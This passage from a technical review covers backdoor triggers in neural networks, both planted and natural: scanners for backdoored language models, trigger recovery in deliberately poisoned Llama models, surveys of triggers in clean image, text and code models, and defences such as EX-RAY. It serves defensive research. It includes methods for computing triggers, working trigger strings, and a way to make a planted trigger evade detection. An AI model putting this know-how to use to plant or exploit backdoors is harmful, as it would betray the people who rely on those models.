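Using the scanner also requires some idea of the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and the search for candidates does work without either. But they gave most weight to entropy when the target was a fixed reply and to attention when it was insecure code. They also judged the fixed replies by similarity and the code with a program that finds security flaws. A tester who doesn't know what the attacker wants would have to run several versions of the scanner, and would miss any misbehaviour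 that none of them measures.

Microsoft lists further limits in its summary. The scanner needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models. It looks for a fixed string, so it isn't designed for triggers whose wording varies or that depend on context.

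### Triggers that are meanings

A model could also misbehave whenever a prompt implies that the year is 2028, whatever its wording, so no single string would be the trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew the misbehaviour. For example, a tester might suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know when it does so.

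Their methods use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The simplest method uses ordinary prompts to compute which features would make the suspicious reply more likely if they were more active. A stronger one uses an optimiser to find a small set of features that produces the reply when added to the model's activity. The researchers then read the features' labels to guess the trigger.

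Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B were each trained to give a fixed reply when a prompt contained a trigger. The first refused to answer anything related to fruit. The second gave its reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third only when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. The models gave the reply to 91–96% of prompts with the trigger and to at most 1% of others.

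The methods that used the known reply recovered all three triggers. Hua designed the astrology model's trigger, and Qin had to find it knowing only the reply. That reply hinted at the trigger by mentioning pseudoscience, but the fruit trigger also appeared when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".

The model with a two-topic trigger, snow and fruit, is the most relevant to the weakness of greedy search. Starting from neutral prompts, the simplest method found features related to snow but none related to fruit. It found the fruit features after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The stronger method found both at once. A step-by-step search can therefore sometimes find a combined trigger, provided that each part leaves some trace inside the model.

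The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. The leading features included ones related to food safety, thunderstorms and computer code. They also tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the planet's two moons, in an unaltered model. A feature related to Mars was among the top ten in only one of the three layers they examined, alongside several unrelated features.

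In both cases, the optimiser found changes that produced the reply, but the features of those changes did not reveal the trigger. Trigger inversion in images has the same problem when it returns a patch that works but isn't the planted one. Qin and colleagues suggest that their methods may be too weak, or that realistic triggers may be harder to reconstruct. They have stopped working on the problem.

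When Reese and colleagues compared a clean question-answering model with one poisoned to respond to the word "playfully", they also could not identify any such feature that was specific to the trigger.

### Is detection computationally infeasible?

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They cite the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

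Detection is still possible even though there are too many phrases to try them all. BAIT needs one pass over the vocabulary, and Microsoft's scanner considers only strings the model has leaked. BAIT had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the TrojAI programme's own language-model round of April 2024. The judgement therefore seems too strong for a trigger with a fixed wording and a fixed reply, at least in models of the sizes tested.

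That success depended on strong backdoors, however. Every trigger in the round had to work on more than 95% of inputs. Reese and colleagues later ran four teams' best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on 12 poisoned models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, though, weaker triggers lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. The later test's 12 models are too few for precise scores, but the result still matters because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need it to work every time.

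The judgement fits the evidence better for triggers defined by meaning, because the methods that recovered them in toy models failed in realistic ones. It is also uncertain how well trigger searches work on larger models. The largest model used to test Microsoft's scanner had 14 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues warn that models with tens or hundreds of billions are growing faster than the defences.

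## Surveys of models nobody tampered with

A search for planted triggers raises a false alarm when it finds a working patch in a clean model. Reese and colleagues suspect that detectors raise more false alarms on clean models with more natural weaknesses. Tao and colleagues studied these weaknesses for their own sake. They downloaded clean models from public sites, searched each one for triggers, and found at least one in every model.

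Their 2024 paper covers 54 models. They randomly picked 20 of the 36 ImageNet classifiers on the official website of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers from 32 in two public code repositories. They also included 14 text models, ten that classify film reviews and four that sort news articles by topic.

Because the 20 classifiers were chosen at random, the result is also evidence about the 16 left out. If four of the 36 ImageNet classifiers had no trigger that this search could find, a random pick of 20 would miss all four only about 3% of the time. So probably at most three of the 36 have no such trigger.

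### Planted triggers as a guide

Tao and colleagues started from 20 published attacks, 11 on images and 9 on text, and looked for triggers of the same forms that nobody had planted. They grouped the attacks by the kind of change each one keeps small. A patch changes few pixels but can change them completely, while a cartoon blended into the picture changes every pixel a little. A colour filter can change every pixel a lot, so they measured the size of its change in features, the values that a separate image-encoding network computes from the picture.

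For each form, an optimiser looks for the trigger g that minimises

the average of L(f(g(x)), y_t) over images x, plus λ · k · (d/β)ᵇ

where d is the distance between the original and the altered image in the chosen space, and β is the limit on that distance. The numbers λ and k set the weight of the penalty, and b is greater than 1. With b = 10, for example, the penalty at half the limit is a thousandth of its value at the limit, and at 20% over the limit it is six times that value. The optimiser can therefore use most of the allowance freely, whereas Neural Cleanse keeps trying to shrink the mask.

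For changes to pixels, g applies the usual mask and pattern, except that both may depend on the image. For changes to features, g encodes the image, passes the encoding through one adjustable convolutional layer and decodes the output.

A trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind. For most kinds, the researchers optimised the trigger on 300 ImageNet or 100 CIFAR-10 images, then measured its attack success rate (ASR) on the whole test set. They tried five or six random target labels for triggers meant to work on every class, and three to five random label pairs for triggers meant to work on one class.

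### What the search found

The table gives the results for the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. Each figure is the highest ASR among the targets tried for a network, averaged over all 20, so a typical target would give a lower figure.

| What the limit applies to | Trigger | ASR, all classes | ASR, one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | Fixed patch | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Number of changed pixels | Patch that varies with the image | 83.6% | 89.2% |
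| Number of changed pixels | Shape and pattern that vary with the image | 57.7% | 47.0% |
| Number of changed pixels | Half of another picture | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Total change to pixels | Slight warping | 31.5% | 44.5% |
| Total change to pixels | Faint noise-like pattern | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| Largest change to a pixel | Blended pattern | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Largest change to a pixel | Reflection, as in glass | 79.7% | 83.9% |
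| Largest change to a pixel | Stripes | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Change to features | Colour filter | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| Change to features | Sunrise style | 89.8% | 96.6% |

The highest figures are the least informative. Replacing half of a picture with part of an aeroplane nearly always changes the model's answer, but it might change a person's answer too. Tao and colleagues call this result unsurprising but still count it as a backdoor.

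Warping was the only kind of trigger that Tao and colleagues concluded does not occur naturally. Their explanation, that such distortions don't happen in the real world, is weak because optimised patches don't either. Their search may have missed warping triggers, although it had recovered effective triggers when they first tested it on poisoned models.

The 22 × 22 pixel patch that had an attack success rate of 93.8% on a clean VGG16 covers 0.9% of the picture. The comparison patch, planted in a poisoned ImageNet model, covers 4.6%, about five times the area.

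They also found fixed colour filters, one for VGG16 and one for a ShuffleNetV2, that made the networks assign a chosen label to up to 98% of the images of one class. The images still looked like the originals seen through a filter. In the sweep by Kihara and colleagues, rotating the hue left most of a network's correct answers unchanged, so an optimiser can find harmful recolourings that a sweep over hue alone would miss.

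All 14 text models had triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. Inserting the word "tomatoes" made the film-review model classify favourable reviews as unfavourable, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%. Making it classify unfavourable reviews as favourable took three words, "compelling refreshing refreshing". These are words of praise, so they are closer to ordinary evidence than "tomatoes" is. For the news classifiers, triggers of two to six words achieved an ASR above 90%. The researchers searched only for inserted words and left altered characters and paraphrased sentences to later work.

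They then tried a form outside the 20, applying the mask and pattern to the image's Fourier transform instead of its pixels. The resulting triggers averaged an ASR of 89.4% in 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks. These triggers look like raindrops or ripples on water and consist mostly of high frequencies, which Krishnamachari and colleagues found CIFAR-10 networks are most sensitive to. Since the first new form they tried worked so well, the 20 known kinds probably cover only some of the triggers in these models.

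### Counting models and triggers

Tao and colleagues report 315 triggers in both the preprint and the 2024 paper, but the preprint covers 56 models and the later paper 54. The two models left out of the later paper analyse compiled programs; one judges whether two programs are similar, and the other predicts function names. In the preprint, inserting five instructions gave an ASR above 80% in these models. The trigger count stayed the same without them, and both versions describe it as covering the four image categories, so it probably comes from the 40 image classifiers alone, at about eight triggers per classifier.

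That number depends on how many forms and targets the researchers tried, so it counts successful searches, not all the triggers in the models. Three existing scanners found far fewer. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and Pixel found 65, all of them patches, which are what these scanners look for. The gap mainly shows that patch scanners miss filters and blended patterns, and is weak evidence of which method is better at finding patches.

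### Data, architecture and training

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural triggers arise mainly from the composition of the training data. They computed four triggers that each worked on three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs, then tried them on five other networks trained on the same images. Most had an attack success rate above 70%, and the least effective changed the predicted label of about half of the test images to the target label.

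The researchers also trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the data, and computed a patch for each. The patches had attack success rates of 92–95% on the networks they were computed for and 81–96% on the other two. All three patches were mostly blue. The researchers suspect that the networks learn the same misleading low-level features from the images.

These tests show that networks trained on the same images share weaknesses, but they don't isolate the data as the cause, because none of them used a different dataset. Even two random 80% samples share about 64% of the full dataset. Training one design on several datasets with the same labels would be more informative, as would removing a suspected feature from the images, retraining and searching again.

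Some of the tests also used an easy target. The triggers for a single class made networks classify dogs as cats, and CIFAR-10 networks often confuse the two without any trigger.

Triggers computed from two networks of one architecture family usually worked better on networks in that family than on others. The difference was largest between convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Triggers from a ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, but a dog-to-cat trigger from the transformer had an attack success rate of 80.4% on the transformer itself and 72.4% on the ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. Some natural triggers may therefore work because they contain real features of the target class, while others may depend on how one kind of network processes pixels.

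To test the effect of the training procedure, the researchers retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, changing one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or batch size. They then applied the triggers from the first experiment. Smaller batches lowered the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points, but it stayed around 50% or higher. Most other settings had little effect.

This experiment measures whether old triggers still work after retraining. The retrained network may have new triggers, so a drop doesn't show that it has fewer overall. Testing that would require a new search in each retrained network.

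### Retraining against the triggers

Tao and colleagues then tried to remove the triggers from one CIFAR-10 network by retraining it. The method computes new triggers throughout retraining and teaches the network to answer correctly despite them. They trained one version of the network against patches and another against triggers in feature space.

| | Original | Trained against patches | Trained against feature triggers |
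|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 93.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| ASR, fixed patch | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
| ASR, patch that varies with the image | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| ASR, shape and pattern that vary | 21.0% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| ASR, half of another picture | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ASR, colour filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| ASR, sunrise style | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |

Each version improved most against the kind of trigger it trained on, and accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. The preprint says that such retraining can remove the vulnerabilities in the study, while the 2024 paper says that it might remove them "to some extent". The later wording fits the results better, because training against patches still left more than a quarter of images vulnerable to a patch, and the results come from a single network. The researchers did not report training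 one network against both kinds of trigger at once.

Defences designed for planted triggers mostly failed. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because a backdoor may depend on them, and then trains the network a little more. It hardly affected natural patches, and Tao and colleagues attribute this to the patches relying on features that the network also needs for ordinary images. STRIP blends each incoming image with others and rejects it if the network's prediction barely changes. Against patches meant to work on every class, it let through fewer than 20% of triggered images in only 4 of 20 ImageNet models.

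They also searched five ResNet-50 networks with different strengths of adversarial training. Patches had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70% in the mildly trained ones. In the most strongly trained network, the search needed a patch well over the size limit, but that network classified only 56.1% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% for a normal network. For triggers in feature space, the ASR was 20% at one training strength and 60% at a higher one, so stronger adversarial training did not reliably protect better.

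### Clean models that read code

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, surveyed models that process program code. Their triggers are new names for a variable or function. A trigger should not change the answer a person would give, and these triggers meet that condition more clearly than a patch or filter does, because renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a program does.

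They fine-tuned three smaller models on clean data for four tasks, with 12 target outputs in all, and tested two larger models on one of the tasks, using four targets. This gives 3 × 12 + 2 × 4 = 44 scenarios. For each one, an optimiser built a name from vocabulary tokens, meant to make the model produce the target output. The table shows the range of attack success rates (ASR) across the targets for three tasks.

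| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder | StarCoder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting defects | 18–57% | 3–10% | 62–74% | – | – |
| Summarising code | 1–10% | 7–22% | 1–5% | 3–8% | 4–10% |
| Repairing code | 2–9% | 1–6% | 1–4% | – | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are prevalent in code models. But if a trigger has to work on most inputs, only three of these 38 results qualify, all in defect detection. The models were also poor at that task, and an answer is easier to change when the model's confidence is low. UniXcoder was right 65.6% of the time and CodeBERT 61.3%, on a yes-or-no question where guessing would give about 50%.

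The rates for summaries are low partly because a name counted only if it made the model replace a word such as "open" with its opposite. Other errors in the summary did not count.

The other six scenarios involved code search and measured how far down the results a snippet appeared. With a trigger, snippets appeared on average 24–32% of the way down the list. After the researchers trained the models to ignore the triggers, the snippets appeared 47–50% of the way down.

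This survey has better evidence on causes than the image survey. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each token in the training data is associated with a target word, then looked for strongly associated tokens in the triggers. In the search and summary tasks, every CodeBERT trigger they list contains at least one such token. For the target word "file", the trigger was "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" and the associated token was "filename". Deleting "filename" moved snippets from 31% to 41% of the way down the list, while deleting other tokens usually made little difference.

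However, without the rest of the trigger, the five tokens with the strongest associations worked only slightly better than random tokens. A tester who looked only for such associations in the training data would therefore miss most of the effect. Changing the training settings hardly affected the triggers for defect detection, whose attack success rate stayed around 40%.

The researchers also tried to attack GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without access to its weights. They trained a small model to imitate its summaries, computed triggers for the small model, and tested them on GPT-3.5. One trigger worked 12% of the time and two others failed.

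Retraining on examples that pair each trigger with the correct answer cut UniXcoder's average attack success rate in defect detection from 68.1% to 1.2%, but this test used the same triggers as the retraining. Chen and colleagues also built a search that restarts with new tokens whenever it stops improving, which found more varied triggers. They acknowledge that the retraining may not protect against triggers that the first search missed.

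### Everyday objects in image collections

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) use the term "natural backdoor" in another sense in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, which also appeared as *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*. They looked for everyday objects that could serve as planted triggers. To train a backdoor that responds to jeans, an attacker needs many photographs of jeans next to other things, which are slow to take. Wenger and colleagues found such photographs in public collections.

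The researchers drew a network in which each point is a kind of object and each line shows how many pictures contain both of the objects it connects. A good candidate for a trigger has strong links to many other objects. In Open Images, for example, jeans often appear with guitars, motorcycles and skateboards. Wheels and chairs were also candidates, as were chain-link fences in ImageNet.

A model trained on these pictures in the ordinary way does not have the backdoor. To plant it, the researchers gave pictures containing the trigger object a false label and trained a model on them. The object then produced that label 68% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 72%. In models trained without the false labels, the object produced that label 0% of the time, and accuracy was 79%.

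These objects are therefore natural things to find in photographs, but for the purposes of a survey of clean models they are planted triggers. The 0% result is also slight evidence about ordinary stimuli, since the objects did not cause that particular error in clean models, though they might have caused others.

### Accidental and deliberate use

Tao and colleagues had access to each classifier's weights and used an optimiser that could adjust every pixel of a patch. The existence of a working pattern is little evidence of how often a camera would record one, because there are so many possible patterns that a huge number could work even if random trials would never find one.

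This does not settle how common accidental triggers are, because real scenes are not random patterns. A direct test would be to paste photographs of ordinary objects, or patches cut from real pictures, onto many images and count how many of these objects and patches act as triggers. The survey did not do this. The plain squares that Reese and colleagues put in traffic-sign images had no effect, unlike many optimised patches, which suggests that patterns that act as triggers are rare.

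Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring how often users would produce a trigger. The token "filename" appears in 3.7% of the Python samples in their dataset. In one search for code that reads credentials from a file, using "filename" as a variable name raised a snippet with a hard-coded password from sixth to second place. A developer could easily cause this by accident, but it is a single example, and "filename" is reasonable evidence that code deals with files.

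Their other examples are less likely to occur by chance. The name "jupyter_eid" made StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project. Each half of that name appears in at most 0.05% of the samples, and both halves would have to appear together.

Tao and colleagues reply that an attacker doesn't need a trigger to be common. They compare natural triggers to software bugs, which intruders can exploit whether or not anyone planted them. An attacker can download a public model, compute a trigger and use it without touching the training data. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) exploited natural triggers in two commercial tools for analysing compiled programs, although neither tool's source code is public.

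*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that every trained network contains directions in its internal activity that an attacker can use as backdoors. Its experiments cover two very different architectures. To turn such a direction into a trigger, someone still has to find a change to the input that moves the network's activity along it.

The reply is sound but limited, because the image survey tested only digital changes to images. An attacker who can edit every image before the model receives it could compute a separate adversarial example for each one, often with a less visible change. A fixed trigger is most useful to someone who can't do that, such as a person putting a sticker on an object, and the survey did not test printed patches. Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to show that a computed pattern can fool a clean model viewing it from a moving car, so the threat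 is real for at least some tasks. It may be smaller for others, since Reese and colleagues found lower success rates for natural triggers on traffic-sign models.

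## Natural and planted triggers compared in the same tests

Surveys show that clean models have natural triggers, but they can't show how closely these resemble planted ones, because the researchers searched different models under different limits. A fairer comparison puts clean and poisoned models through the same test. The result still depends on which property the test compares:

- Origin: whether somebody altered the model to make it respond to the trigger.
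- Strength: the share of inputs on which the trigger works.
- Size: how much of the input the trigger changes.
- Specificity: whether the trigger works on every class or only turns one class into another.
- Mechanism: which features inside the network the trigger acts on.
- Response to repair: how easily retraining removes the trigger.

Natural and planted triggers differ in origin by definition. They differ in kind on another property only if the two groups barely overlap on it, so that a tester could use that property alone to tell whether somebody had planted a trigger. If the averages differ but the groups overlap more than that, the difference is one of degree.

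### The TrojAI patch experiment

The most direct comparison of the strength of natural and planted triggers comes from the TrojAI programme. Reese and colleagues used the test models from round 11, which classified traffic signs that a program had pasted onto background scenes. The planted triggers were colour filters and polygons on the sign. For both clean and poisoned models, they optimised patches that made the model give the same wrong label to signs of one randomly chosen class. They tried three patch sizes in each of two positions on 256 × 256 pixel images.

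| Position | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, top right corner | 16 × 16 pixels | 32 × 32 pixels | 48 × 48 pixels |
| On the sign | 5–15% of the sign | 35–50% of the sign | 50–75% of the sign |

Small patches on the sign matched the planted polygons in size and position, so they give the fairest comparison. For each attack, the researchers recorded the median and the highest attack success rate (ASR) over five runs.

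Large background patches nearly always had a high ASR, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. For small background patches, the median ASR was usually below 20%. Small patches on the sign had a higher ASR on average. Clean and poisoned models had similar results overall, though the averages were slightly lower for the poisoned ones. However, small and medium patches on the sign had an unusually high ASR in some poisoned models.

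To find out why, Reese and colleagues examined the small on-sign patches with an ASR above 80% in poisoned models. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced that trigger's target label. When it had none, only 18% produced the target label of any planted trigger in the model. Most of the patches that reproduced a planted trigger's effect also looked like the planted polygon, so the optimiser had rediscovered many of the planted triggers.

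The researchers then removed every patch that shared a source class or target label with a planted trigger. The remaining patches had similar attack success rates on clean and poisoned models at every size and position. None of the remaining small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time.

The TrojAI final report states the 80% limit for patches that share a label with a planted trigger. This contradicts its account of the strong patches, many of which produced the planted target label. The sentence makes sense only if a "not" is missing and the limit applies to the patches left after the removal.

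The researchers removed patches by label, not by success rate, so the removal doesn't explain the limit. The optimiser could also find strong patches, since it did so where there was a planted trigger. But the researchers ran it for only a few classes per model, so it may have missed strong natural triggers for others. The planted triggers were also designed to be strong, and an attacker might settle for a weaker one.

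As a control, Reese and colleagues replaced the optimised pattern with plain black, random noise, or an image of a sign the model had not learned. In the background, only the unfamiliar sign had any effect, and it was much less effective than an optimised patch. When placed on the sign being classified, all three caused more errors, perhaps because they hid part of the symbol. At the small size, noise and unfamiliar signs nearly always had an ASR below 10%, while black sometimes had a higher one. Optimised patches were the most effective throughout, so covering part of the sign does not account for their success.

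### Why the ImageNet patch was stronger

The patch that Tao and colleagues found for a clean VGG16 network had an ASR of 93.8%, well above the 80% limit, possibly because of its size. It covered about 1% of the picture, while the TrojAI background patches covered 0.4%, 1.6% and 3.5%. The medium background patches, which were slightly larger than Tao and colleagues' patch, also often had a high ASR in clean models. The 80% limit applies only to small patches on the sign, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

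The TrojAI patches also had to work under more varied conditions, which makes such patches harder to find. Tao and colleagues pasted a fixed patch onto finished photographs, so the network always received the same patch pixels. In TrojAI, a patch on a sign moved with the sign, and the image generator then added effects such as rain and fog.

Many round 11 models also had some adversarial training, while the VGG16 network had ordinary training. Tao and colleagues found that they needed larger patches when searching for triggers in models with strong adversarial training. They picked the 93.8% patch to illustrate natural triggers, so it isn't a typical result.

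These differences make it impossible to attribute the gap to one cause. A researcher could separate their effects by running Tao and colleagues' search on the round 11 models, or by planting a polygon in a VGG16 network and testing both kinds of trigger on the same photographs. So far, the evidence shows a clear gap in strength between natural and planted triggers only for small patches on traffic signs.

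### Size and specificity

Size does not distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. The natural patch in VGG16 was about a fifth the size of the planted patch that Tao and colleagues compared it with. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the planted polygons in TrojAI round 2 covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels. Natural patches in clean models from the same round fell within that range.

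The number of classes a trigger works on doesn't distinguish natural triggers from planted ones either, although natural triggers often connect two similar classes. For example, Liu and colleagues describe a clean ImageNet network that classified 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird, when the pictures included a 25 × 25 pixel patch that resembled a junco's eyes and beak. But Tao and colleagues also found natural patches that worked on every class, and TrojAI included planted triggers that worked on only one.

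### Clean models that most detectors misjudged

If natural triggers closely resemble planted ones, different detectors should raise false alarms on the same clean models. Reese and colleagues looked for such models in rounds 1 to 12, using each team's best detector and leaving out detectors with poor scores. They counted a clean model as misjudged if at least half of the remaining detectors flagged it as poisoned.

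This happened to 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, over all twelve rounds. The rate was 1–3% in rounds 2, 11 and 12, and 4–14% in the other nine.

The researchers then checked whether the misjudged models had anything in common. For each setting, such as the number of classes or the training dataset, they compared the misjudged models with 10,000 random groups of the same size. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and it tended to be higher in the misjudged models. It also tended to be higher in the misjudged models in round 5, and half of those 36 models had trained on grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets.

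The round 4 result is weak because it rests on six models. The researchers also tested each setting separately at the 95% level, so about one setting in 20 would stand out by chance. The link to adversarial training is more convincing because it appeared in more than one round, though not in all of them, and many clean models with strong adversarial training caused no false alarms.

The direction of the link is surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, the programme introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. The models with the most adversarial training should therefore have caused fewer false alarms. Perhaps adversarial training changes a network in ways that confuse detectors without creating a natural trigger. Reese and colleagues call the misjudged models "candidates" because they had not confirmed natural triggers in them.

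The patch experiment cannot settle this, because only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 was misjudged by this measure. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not appear to distort the programme's scores. Their conclusion is reasonable for round 11, but the experiment provides little evidence about round 5, which used text and had many more misjudged models.

For round 2, Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, whereas Reese and colleagues count only 2 of 72 clean models as misjudged. The 40% matches the result of one scanner, ABS, which flagged 218 of the 552 models (39.5%) when the search allowed patches of up to 900 pixels. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400. Liu and colleagues chose a generous limit because they wanted many false alarms to test their own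 method on.

Reese and colleagues' figure is much lower partly because a model counted only if half the teams made the same mistake on it. If five teams each independently flagged 15% of clean models, at least three would flag the same model only about 2.7% of the time. One of the best entries in round 2 also combined ABS with EX-RAY, a method designed to remove these false alarms. The sample of 72 models is small, so the true share could be as high as about 10%.

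The two figures are compatible because one measures how often a permissive search finds a patch in a clean model, and the other how often good detectors agree on a false alarm.

### Does a trigger use the features that separate two classes?

EX-RAY tests for a difference in how the two kinds of trigger work. It assumes that a natural trigger makes an image look more like the target class to the network, while a planted trigger works through features unrelated to the difference between the image's original class and the target class. In one clean TrojAI model, for example, two kinds of sign were both blue octagons and differed only in the central symbol. The trigger ABS found for this pair resembled the target sign's symbol.

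The method runs images of the victim class V and the target class T through the network up to a late layer. This layer outputs feature maps, each showing where in the image one feature occurs. An optimiser then searches for the smallest set of maps that determines the label. The network must output T when these maps come from a T image and the rest from a V image, and V when the sources are swapped.

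The result is a mask, M₁, with a value from 0 to 1 for each map. The method then computes a second mask, M₂, by comparing V images with the same images after adding the trigger. EX-RAY considers the trigger natural if

sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(sum of M₁, sum of M₂)

where the minimum on the left is taken map by map, and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has five maps and M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8). If M₂ is (0, 0.2, 1, 0, 0.6), the shared part is 1.6 out of 1.8, or 89%, so the trigger uses mostly the features that separate the classes. If M₂ is (1, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.2), the shared part is 0.2 out of 1.8, or 11%, which suggests a planted trigger.

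Two masks can differ by chance even when they represent similar features, so EX-RAY also tests each mask in place of the other. If the labels still change as intended on more than 80% of images, it classifies the trigger as natural.

Swapping in both directions matters because a trigger can work by suppressing features of V instead of adding features of T. In one clean model, masks computed in one direction shared only one map, although the trigger was natural. The two-way masks overlapped substantially.

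Liu and colleagues ran ABS on clean and poisoned models, then used EX-RAY to discard triggers that it classified as natural. The table shows how many models remained flagged.

| Models and trigger type | Poisoned, ABS alone | Poisoned, with EX-RAY | Clean, ABS alone | Clean, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
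| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78–100% of the false alarms, so most of the triggers that ABS found in clean models used the features that separate the classes. But in the TrojAI rounds it also cleared 15–30% of the poisoned models that ABS had flagged. EX-RAY may have judged the trigger correctly in some of these cases, because ABS can find a natural trigger in a poisoned model and miss the planted one.

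In at least one case, though, EX-RAY classified a planted trigger as natural. The victim and target signs differed mainly in border color, red or white, and the trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY also failed on a clean model with two nearly identical signs. Almost any small change made the model classify one as the other, so the trigger did not need to resemble the target.

An attacker can also deliberately make the mechanisms more alike. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network so that images with the trigger produced internal activity similar to what real target images produce. At the strongest setting that still gave a usable network, their detector flagged the poisoned network, but it also flagged 13 of 20 clean ones. The attack also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to 82%, which might make a buyer suspicious.

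### The hyperplane claim

*Training with More Confidence* (2022) reports that backdoor-related neurons, unlike ordinary ones, form a hyperplane, which is a flat surface defined by one linear equation (a line in two dimensions or a plane in three). It attributes the hyperplane to the piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU, that networks use.

For example, suppose an image has three pixels and the trigger sets the third to 1. Every image with the trigger then lies on the plane x₃ = 1, whatever the values of the other two pixels. If the trigger always works, the network gives the target label everywhere on that plane. A larger patch fixes more pixels, so the images with the trigger lie in a flat region with fewer dimensions.

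*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) applies the same idea to internal features. It looks for a region of the form

H = {a : m · a = m · t}

where a is the network's internal activity, m is a mask that selects some of the features, and t gives the values that the trigger sets them to. This covers triggers such as colour filters, which change each image's pixels differently but may push the same few features to similar values. The search tries every label and limits the size of m, much as Neural Cleanse limits the size of a patch.

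The hyperplane claim is about how backdoor neurons differ from ordinary neurons, so it does not compare planted triggers with natural ones. Any fixed patch confines the images containing it to a flat region, whether or not anyone planted the patch as a trigger. A clean network that gives one label to 93.8% of photographs with a certain patch responds to that region much as a backdoored network would. The geometry alone therefore does not show that planted triggers differ in kind from natural ones.

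In related work on UNICORN, Wang and colleagues found that when a successful planted trigger sets certain neurons to particular values, the network gives the target label regardless of the other neurons' values. UNICORN therefore requires the triggers it recovers to have the same effect.

With this requirement, UNICORN correctly classified 38 of 40 CIFAR-10 networks in its patch test, so it found a trigger with an ASR above 90% in at most two of the 20 clean networks. Tao and colleagues did not impose the requirement, and their best patches for clean CIFAR-10 networks averaged an ASR of 88.3%, close to that threshold. This might mean that natural patches rarely override the other neurons in this way. But the two searches also used different networks and limits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

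### Response to repair

Natural triggers seem harder to remove than planted ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 networks. They added recovered triggers to images, kept the correct labels, and retrained the networks on these images, repeating this until accuracy had fallen by a set amount. They then measured how large a trigger had to be to work on the repaired networks.

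| | Natural triggers | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Average trigger size before repair | 25.8 | 19 |
| Average trigger size after repair | 60.2 | 97 |
| Average accuracy before repair | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Average accuracy after repair | 85.9% | 85.4% |

The planted triggers had to grow to about five times their original size, while the natural ones had to grow to 2.3 times theirs. Repairing the clean networks also reduced accuracy more than repairing the networks with planted triggers. Liu and colleagues argue that correct examples can break a planted association because the ordinary data do not support it. A natural trigger between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, may use features that the network needs to tell them apart.

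*Training with More Confidence* found an even larger gap with a training method designed to prevent hyperplanes. The ASR of planted triggers fell from 93.34% to 1.91%, while the ASR of natural triggers fell only by a factor of 1.75, which would take a trigger that worked on 80% of images down to about 46%. But planted triggers are easier to remove in this comparison, because a training method can stop a network from learning false labels, and clean data contain none.

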